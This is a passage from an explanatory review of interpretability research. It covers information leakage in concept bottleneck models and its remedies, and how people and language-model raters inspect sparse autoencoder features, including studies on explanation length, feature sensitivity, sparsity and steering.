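where I(ĉᵢ; y) is the information that the predicted score gives about the label, and I(cᵢ; y) is the information that the true concept gives. In the bird example, the true concept gives no information about the species and the score gives all of it, so the CTL is 1. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much two predicted scores reveal about each other with how much the two true concepts do.

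Both measures were close to zero for models with rounded concepts, as they should be. Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with the loss after correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation for the older Oracle Impurity Score ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and the score was well above zero even for rounded concepts. Almudévar and colleagues, however, found that the older score ranked different kinds of model in much the same order as their own leakage test. The older score may be good enough for comparing very different designs, but CTL looks safer for tuning one design.

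Almudévar and colleagues' test requires labels for attributes that the bottleneck doesn't use. It trains one classifier to predict such an attribute from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. The second classifier's improvement over the first measures how much information the scores add. In pictures of a robot arm holding an object, the scores from a bottleneck for recognising the object's shape removed 28% of the uncertainty about the arm's horizontal position, which was not one of its concepts. They also removed 7% of the uncertainty about the vertical position, which was irrelevant to the label. For bird attributes the average was 4%, so the size of the problem varies a lot between tasks.

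### Whether sparsity reduces leakage

Using fewer concepts doesn't necessarily limit the hidden information, because a single score can take any value between 0 and 1. Margeloiu and colleagues' x-ray models had only one concept each, yet the scores from the jointly trained ones still carried a lot of hidden information.

The effect of shortening the concept list depends on how the scores are trained. If they are trained without the label, a shorter list reduces leakage, because each concept gives the label layer another measurement of the input. In Mahinpei and colleagues' test with random concepts, the advantage of exact scores over rounded ones grew from 3 points with one concept to 14 with 100. In joint training, a shorter list can increase leakage, because it omits more of what the label depends on and training can encode that information in the remaining scores. When Parisini and colleagues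 removed a large share of the concepts, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons.

A simple label layer can cause leakage too. Suppose a species always has either wing bars or an eye ring, but never both. No weighted sum of the two true concepts can identify it, so joint training may distort the scores until a weighted sum works. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons when a linear layer had to learn a non-linear rule. Setting most of the layer's weights to zero restricts it further and could increase leakage.

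Sparse activations remove small differences between scores below the threshold, but not between scores above it. The choice of active concepts can also reveal the label, as with the learned gates in Panousis and Marcos's bird models. An explanation that lists only "wing bars" looks cleaner than one that lists 50 concepts, but its one score may contain more hidden information. None of these experiments varied a sparsity penalty on its own while measuring leakage, so a designer who tries several concept budgets should repeat the leakage tests at each one.

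### What the remedies cost

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 gives both birds the same value, so the label layer can no longer distinguish them. But rounding also turns an uncertain 0.51 for a blurred photograph into a definite yes. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* restores some of this uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during prediction. Using dropout with rounded concepts raised accuracy on ambiguous data and kept it near 50% when the concepts were uninformative.

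Rounded concepts can still carry hidden information, although by the definition above they can't leak. 100 random yes-or-no concepts were enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant concepts can pass on unintended information after rounding.

Another remedy is to train the label layer only on the true concepts. Its input is then 1 for both birds, so it can't learn to use the difference between 0.51 and 0.59, although the scores still contain it. This raises the error only slightly when the concepts are good. With all ten x-ray concepts, the error was 0.44, compared with 0.42 for joint training. The error rises more when the concepts leave out something important, because the label layer can't use anything else.

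Almudévar and colleagues add the missing penalty to the training loss. The penalty pulls each score towards a fixed value, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so both birds should end up near +3. Random noise added to the scores during training also masks small differences. A person correcting a score can then use the same two values instead of estimating them from percentiles of the training data.

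The table compares this "minimal" bottleneck with other designs. The second column shows the fraction of uncertainty about the arm's horizontal position that the scores remove, and the others show label accuracy.

| Design | Position revealed (%) | Robot arm (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Birds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1 | 99.9 | 73.8 | 77.6 |
| Concept embeddings | 43.2 | 100.0 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
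| Rounded concepts, predicted in sequence | 28.2 | 24.2 | 68.9 | 75.5 |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 72.4 | 78.3 |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 70.5 | 73.5 |

The fall from 99.9% to about 24% on the robot-arm pictures shows that the given concepts contain little information about the object's shape, so most of the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy came from leakage. In the third row, the position information is still in the scores before rounding, but the label layer receives only the rounded values. On the birds, a weak penalty reduced leakage slightly without lowering accuracy. Correcting concepts by hand also worked best with a weak or medium penalty, whereas correcting many concepts in an ordinary bottleneck could increase the error.

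Concept embeddings represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number. This leaves more room for other information. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts barely changed such a model's accuracy, and they consider the design poorly suited to high-risk uses.

A side channel carries the extra information openly. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a 2022 design that combines rounded concepts with unnamed yes-or-no values. This can restore accuracy, but the label may then depend mostly on the unnamed values, so a person can't understand the decision or change it by correcting a concept. In a three-concept test, Mahinpei and colleagues found that an extra unlabelled score didn't reliably capture the missing concept and that the named scores remained impure.

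### GlanceNets

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) treats leakage as a problem of unfamiliar inputs. A concept model trained only on the digits 4 and 5 still has to give an 8 some score, and that score can carry unintended information about the 8.

A GlanceNet is a variational autoencoder with two groups of features. The first group represents named concepts and is trained with concept labels. The second helps rebuild the image but has no effect on the predicted label. Each class has a prototype in the feature space. The model rejects an input if its features lie too far from every prototype, or if the decoder can't rebuild it well. Marconato and colleagues set these limits so that 95% of the training examples pass.

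The GlanceNets paper repeated the digit test after training the concepts only on fours and fives. It defined leakage as 2 × |accuracy − 0.5|, so 0% is chance and 100% is perfect prediction. Leakage was about 28% for an ordinary bottleneck (an accuracy of 64%), about 2% for the GlanceNet, and about 30% for the GlanceNet without its rejection step. In a second test, with simple shapes whose position determined the label, leakage was 80% for the bottleneck, negligible for the full GlanceNet, and 98% for the GlanceNet without rejection.

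The improvement therefore came from rejection rather than from disentangled features. It was also partly a result of how the researchers measured it, because they gave every rejected image a random label and the GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the digits. Rejecting an unfamiliar input is often sensible, but someone else then has to classify it. Rejection also wouldn't help with the two birds if both species were in the training data.

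### Alignment with a person's concepts

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give a more general account of what leakage violates. They imagine a person with one knob for each concept, who turns the knobs and watches the model's features. The features are aligned with the person's concepts if they meet two conditions:

- As long as a concept stays fixed, its feature stays fixed, whatever else changes.
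- Turning a concept's knob in one direction moves its feature, on average, in one direction.

The first condition is a form of disentanglement. The wing-bar score fails it because the score moves from 0.51 to 0.59 when the species changes and the wing bars stay the same. Marconato and colleagues show that aligned features can't leak, since a feature that carried information about anything outside its concept would break this condition.

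The second condition makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. Suppose a feature depends only on an object's size, but takes the values 3, 1, 4 and 2 for sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4. The feature is disentangled, but a person changing the size would struggle to recognise what it measures.

Features for correlated concepts, such as a bed and a lamp, can meet both conditions, because someone can add a bed to a room without adding a lamp. The definition also allows several features to represent the same concept. When one concept actually influences another, Marconato and colleagues suggest separating groups of concepts rather than individual concepts.

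The conditions also have to hold for properties that did not vary during training. This may explain why the GlanceNet leaked information without rejection, since its training data gave no information about how the two features would respond to other digits. Alignment is easy to test with computer-generated pictures, where every property can be changed separately, but much harder to test with photographs.

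Alignment also depends on the person. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" in an explanation that a patient couldn't follow. Labels from an existing dataset may use a familiar name in a different sense, so a model can match the labels well and still mislead the reader.

### When the given concepts don't fit

A missing concept can change how the others relate. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who knows only the distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. Going underground can shorten both distances, which makes no sense to the traveller without the concept of depth.

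The method looks for this pattern in the signs of three relationships. North distance, south distance and depth are all negatively related to each other, even though the distances' negative relationships to depth would suggest that the distances are positively related. This contradiction is called frustration.

To find hidden information in a model's concept scores, Parisini and colleagues train a bottleneck, a sparse autoencoder and an ordinary classifier on the same activations. They then compare the directions of the known concepts with the autoencoder's entries, giving more weight to directions that change the classifier's prediction near its decision boundary. The score for each pair of known concepts comes from the entry that most strongly contradicts their relationship.

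In 600 artificial datasets, frustration lowered the bottleneck's accuracy and distorted the relationships between its predicted concepts. The ordinary classifier did equally well whether the hidden concepts contradicted the known ones or reinforced them. The weighted comparison detected frustration, but ordinary cosine similarity did not reliably detect it.

Parisini and colleagues also tried the method on two real tasks. The first was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and sentiment intensity as the missing one. The second was to distinguish gulls from terns, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the missing one. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the two known ones.

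The evidence from these two tasks is modest. Each comparison used ten training runs and had a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers also chose the missing concepts in advance, so the tests don't show that the method can discover an unknown one.

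## Having people inspect the features

People usually name a feature by looking at inputs that activate it, guessing the concept, and then testing the guess. In experiments, people recognise the pattern behind a dictionary entry more reliably than the pattern behind a single neuron, and they work faster with short lists of concepts. There is less evidence that sparser features are easier to understand. A feature that is easy to understand may still fail to activate on many cases of its concept, or have little effect when used to steer the model.

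### An inspection, step by step

For example, a person can check in five steps whether an entry in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a bird classifier stands for wing bars.

1. Look at the photographs that activate the feature most, and then at a sample of weaker ones.
2. Write down a name that is specific enough to be wrong. "White wing bars" rules out more than "wings" does.
3. Take new photographs, predict from the name alone which ones activate the feature and how strongly, and compare the predictions with the real activations.
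4. Collect photographs that do show wing bars, including unusual ones, and count how many leave the feature inactive.
5. Raise the feature's activation or set it to zero, and record what happens to the output.

Weaker examples matter because there are usually so many of them. The table gives invented results for the first step, with 20 photographs checked in each range.

| Activation | Share of all activations (%) | Photographs with wing bars, out of 20 |
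|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 to 8 | 18 | 15 |
| 0 to 4 | 80 | 6 |

Over all its activations, this feature is right about wing bars only about 40% of the time, although someone who looked only at the top row would think it was perfect. Ignoring activations below 4 raises this to 78%, but the feature then misses more birds. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in a language model, where keeping only strong activations made features easier to interpret but left fewer of them.

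The name also depends on which pictures the inspector looks at. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used an automatic method to name 123 neurons of a scene classifier, once with each of two collections of labelled images. The two names were very different for 60 of the neurons. The method named one neuron "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. They recommend using images similar to the ones the model was trained on.

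For text, *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for inspecting features. It shows a feature's strongest examples, the model's right and wrong predictions on the texts that activate it, and a box where users can test their own text. It can also rank features by a chosen kind of error, such as science articles misclassified as business news, which helps an inspector with thousands of features decide where to start.

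Five PhD students who worked on interpretability tried the tool on a news classifier. They found the rankings helpful, but the examples showed only a few words around each activation. When the model seemed wrong, they often couldn't tell whether the mistake was in the model or in the article's label. Copying an example into the test box could also give different activations, because words outside the visible snippet had influenced the original ones. An inspector should therefore be able to see the whole text, and should test predictions on whole texts.

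As an example of the last step, Shi and colleagues set the activation of a feature for the Olympics to 20, and the language model talked about the Olympics whatever the question was. This shows that the feature affects the output, but the intervention may have changed other things too. Mueller and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that an inspector should also measure other concepts.

### What each property saves the inspector

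Sparsity reduces the number of features a person has to read for one input. Kerrigan and colleagues' SAE has 6,144 features, of which eight are active on each token. On average, each feature is active on one token in 768, so a person checking it also has fewer activations to go through. The reduction is less helpful for whole texts, since an article of 300 tokens can have up to 2,400 activations. Most of the students wanted to see all the features active on a text, which would require another way to shorten the list.

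Disentanglement is meant to make individual features easier to name, which sparsity doesn't do. If a feature responds to both wing bars and striped leaves, the inspector has to discover both concepts, and the strongest examples may show only one of them. Even an inspector who finds both can't trace the feature's activation, or the effect of changing it, to one of the two.

Completeness also reduces the work of removing a concept. When about ten features carry one concept, as in Mueller and colleagues' experiments, someone who wants to remove it has to find and test all of them.

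### Explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts

The most direct test of short explanations is Ramaswamy and colleagues' study with 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each participant saw ten photographs and one kind of explanation. For the concept explanations, the participant marked each concept on a list as present or absent. The page then computed a score for each of four kinds of scene by adding the positive or negative weights of the concepts marked present, and the participant guessed which scene the model had predicted.

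A fourth group saw no concepts. For each scene, they saw ten photographs that the model had assigned to it. The figures for recognised concepts are the average share of a photograph's concepts that participants found.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph (seconds) | Concepts recognised (%) | Correct model predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
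| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Example photographs | 11.6 | – | 60.0 |

People took more time on longer lists but found a smaller share of the concepts. They spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32, so they may have missed some because they were hurrying.

Shorter lists did not noticeably help people predict the model, as all three concept groups scored near 64%. Every group learned something, since guessing among four scenes would give 25%. The concept groups' five-point lead over example photographs is uncertain, because its standard error is about seven points if the groups were about equal in size.

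For the concept groups, the answer counted in the last column is the scene with the highest score, given the concepts a participant marked. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the correct concepts lead to the model's actual prediction. Someone who marked every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100%, and the missing 36 points come from mistakes in recognising concepts. Accuracy may have stayed level because a longer list contains more evidence, so each missed concept matters less.

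The study supports keeping lists short to save time and reduce mistakes, but it does not show that shorter lists help people understand a model better. It also tested the length of the list rather than the number of active concepts, since participants had to judge absent concepts too. An interface that shows only the concepts the model detected would spare people most of this work, but they might then accept the model's mistakes without checking.

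In the second part of the study, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. The page showed how often explanations of each length agreed with the model, so participants could weigh correctness against simplicity. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, with 16 the most popular, and only 6% chose 64. These numbers are within the range that designers try for bottlenecks, but Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that a developer looking for errors may accept a longer list than a lay reader would.

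### Single neurons or dictionary entries

Several studies have tested whether people find dictionary entries easier to interpret than neurons. An early result came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues that compared sparse, non-negative word vectors with dense ones. Both kinds predicted human behaviour and brain activity about equally well, but in a test of interpretability, precision was 92% for the sparse vectors and 46% for the dense ones.

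*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest comparison for images, with 481 people recruited for three experiments. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a feature and nine that didn't, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Random guessing would be right half the time.

The features were 80 neurons from each network and one dictionary entry for each neuron. To find each entry, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that most activate the neuron and decomposed the whole layer's activations for them into ten directions. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of directions without any negative numbers. This method tends to give sparse results even without a sparsity penalty. They picked the direction that was most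 often the strongest in those images as the entry.

In the first experiment, if the nine strong examples all showed monkeys and the other nine didn't, a participant could choose the monkey without noticing the pattern that activates the feature. The contrasting images in the other two experiments therefore came from the same or related categories.

| Experiment | Neurons (% correct) | Dictionary entries (% correct) |
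|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet50, related categories | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16, related categories | 77.1 | 81.5 |

People did better with dictionary entries in all three. If participants either saw the pattern or guessed, 76.2% correct for neurons means they saw it in about 52% of trials, and 85.1% for dictionary entries means about 70%. The dictionary entries became easier to read in deeper layers, while the neurons showed no clear improvement. The entries also influenced the networks' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so the gain in readability didn't come from choosing unimportant features.

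The choice of features affected which network looked more interpretable. ResNet50 and VGG16 did about equally well when people inspected neurons, but ResNet50 did better when they inspected dictionary entries. Its dictionary entries were spread over more neurons, which suggests more superposition, so judging ResNet50 by its neurons would underestimate how readable its concepts are.

These results don't transfer directly to SAEs. Colin and colleagues avoided SAEs because SAE results depend heavily on the training settings. They used small dictionaries, each covering only the images that activate one neuron. They also took all the examples of a feature from the top of its range, so the test skips weaker activations, which a feature's name often doesn't fit. They mention an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues that sampled the whole range for 162 features of a language model. That study also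 favoured dictionary entries, but a single author did all the ratings.

A newer study suggests that naming a feature is easier than predicting its activations. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) showed people five photographs of birds, each divided into 16 squares, with the activation of an SAE feature shown in each square. Participants described the concept and then predicted whether the activation in every square of ten more photographs was low, medium or high. Most of the 16 people whose answers counted recognised the two features as "branches" and "water", but the group's predictions had average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63 with the real activations. This small test took an average of 25 minutes, so checking thousands of features this way would be impractical.

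### Language models as raters

Because human inspection is slow, most researchers now use a language model instead. Bills and colleagues introduced the method for neurons in 2023. One language model is given examples with their activations and writes a description. A second model, or the same one, is given only the description and some new examples and predicts the activations. The feature gets a high score if the predictions are accurate. This automates the naming and prediction steps of a human inspection.

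The score has several versions. Bills and colleagues had the model predict the strength of each activation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the model predicts only which texts activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct answers. Shi and colleagues skip the prediction and ask GPT-4o to rate each feature from 1 to 5. This is cheaper, but it doesn't test whether the description works on new text.

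For images, Chiaburu and colleagues add a step in which a model describes each of the 16 squares in words. Another model then reads the descriptions with their activations, names the concept, and predicts the activations for ten new pictures, five of which activate the feature strongly. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Shuffling the descriptions between squares lowered the average score from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depend on what the squares show. But a low score can also mean that the descriptions left out what the feature responds to.

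It is still uncertain how well these scores agree with people. In Chiaburu and colleagues' study, the model and the participants tended to do well on the same pictures (correlation 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but this result comes from only 14 pictures and two features. The model also predicted both features better than the average participant did, so a feature that gets a good score from a model may be harder for a person to use.

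Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human raters on 100 features and found that most ratings differed by less than two points. This is a lenient test on a 1-to-5 scale, particularly when the average is above 4, because two raters who mostly give fours and fives will rarely differ by two points even if they disagree about which features are better.

Scores can also change when someone repeats the test. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, rejected the language-model score they tested because it was too unreliable. Their alternative collects the words that activate a feature most, and the nearby words that matter most to the activation, and measures how similar these words are in meaning. It gives the same result every time, can use more than 2,000 samples per feature, and correlates highly with human ratings. The language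 models in that comparison are now old, and the measure may undervalue features for grammar or spelling, whose examples need not have related meanings. Still, running an automated score twice on the same features is an easy way to check how far to trust it.

### Features that miss their own concept

A feature can get a perfect automated score while missing most cases of its concept. Suppose a "watermelon" feature activates on only two out of every ten texts about watermelons. The test mixes ten texts that activate the feature with ten random ones, and a language model uses the feature's name to predict which ones activate it. The model can get all twenty right because random texts rarely mention watermelons, so the test is unlikely to include the watermelon texts that the feature misses.

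In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) develop a test for such misses. They collect 15 short texts that activate a feature and prompt a language model to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They don't give the language model a description of the feature, so a bad description can't affect the result.

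They applied this to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Most of the features they tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. These features are a small minority, but a person inspecting their examples could not tell that their sensitivity is low. The correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24.

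To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, human raters compared texts with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They called 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. The failures therefore seem to be cases where the feature should have activated but didn't.

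The share of unreliable features could be higher in the whole dictionary, because Tian and colleagues excluded about 79% of the features they sampled. The excluded features either activated too rarely to supply 15 examples or often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. High sensitivity also doesn't rule out absorption. If a "starts with S" feature never activates on "short", that word won't be among its examples, and nothing in them would prompt the language model to use it in new ones. An inspector who needs to find every case should start from an independent list of cases, such as all the English words that start with S.

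Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Smaller SAEs of seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, showed the same trend. Readability scores for single features can easily fail to reflect such differences, as they did with the drop in absorption under C2R.

### Does a lower L0 make features easier to read?

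Many researchers treat a low L0 as a sign of interpretability, and some evidence supports this. In Shi and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.2 1B, the average rating of TopK features fell from above 4.0 at an L0 of 48 to about 3.7 at 72.

The drop is small, and each average covers 100 features. If individual ratings vary by about one point, the difference is roughly twice its standard error. Shi and colleagues describe the scores as indicative. None of the other designs showed a clear decline. ReLU and Gated SAEs had low ratings at every L0. RouteSAE, which Shi and colleagues propose, stayed above 4.4 throughout. It also uses TopK, but for each input it first chooses which of the model's layers to read from. So the choice of layer and design mattered more in this test than a difference of 24 active features.

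Chiaburu and colleagues compared designs over a much wider range. They trained three kinds of SAE, each with 12,288 entries, on three image networks and three datasets. One kind of SAE uses matching pursuit, which adds one entry at a time, always choosing the one that best fits what is still unexplained.

| Design | Active entries per image patch | Average automated score |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,100 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
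| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

The sparsest design did best overall, but the densest did better than the one in the middle. Across all 27 SAEs, no standard measure, including sparsity, correlated strongly with the score. Since each design had only one level of sparsity, the experiment can't separate the effect of L0 from that of the design. Even so, it shows that comparing L0 is a poor way to tell which of two SAEs with different designs people will find easier to read.

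L0 can also rise without making individual features harder to interpret. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined the features of eight SAEs, in one version by training each new SAE on what the previous ones had failed to reconstruct. The combined dictionary has many more active features per input than a single SAE, but its features were about as interpretable or more so. Each of the eight SAEs is still sparse by itself, which helps explain this result. But a person explaining one input would have many more features to read, and the score for single features doesn't measure that.

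A low L0 can also cause problems for the inspector. In Tian and colleagues' tests, SAEs of the same size had higher sensitivity when more features were active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a low L0 leads to mixing of concepts. Both findings are reasons not to lower the L0 just to get cleaner examples. It makes more sense to choose the L0 for the quality of the features and then show the reader only the strongest ones.

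### Readable features and useful features

Many people inspect features because they want to steer a model, and assume the readable ones will steer it best. Wang and colleagues tested this with 90 SAEs for three language models, covering five designs and six L0 levels. For each SAE, they compared the average automated interpretability score with how well its features steered the model.

To steer with a feature, they added a multiple of its direction to the model's activations. A language model then gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction, and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a single 0 makes the score 0. A feature therefore scores 0 if the text contains its concept but doesn't follow the instruction at all.

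More readable SAEs were somewhat better for steering. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that in about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the more readable features also had the higher steering score. The link was strongest for sparse SAEs and disappeared as the L0 rose:

| L0 | Rank correlation between readability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
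| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row is based on only 15 SAEs, and only the first is clearly different from zero. The pattern fits the idea that sparsity helps connect what a feature looks like with what it does, but that idea needs a larger test.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best. They amplified one feature at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next words rose or fell. Choosing the features that caused the largest changes raised the steering score by an average of 53% over an earlier selection method. Among these features, readability was no longer linked to how well a feature steered.

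A feature can be easy to read because it reliably detects something in the input, such as a mention of the Olympics, and still have little effect on what the model writes next. Wang and colleagues compared averages for whole SAEs, so their results don't show that readability is useless for choosing between two features in the same SAE. But they do suggest that someone who wants to steer a model should first find the features that change its output, and only then inspect and name them. Someone who wants a detector can skip the steering test, but should look much harder for cases the feature misses.
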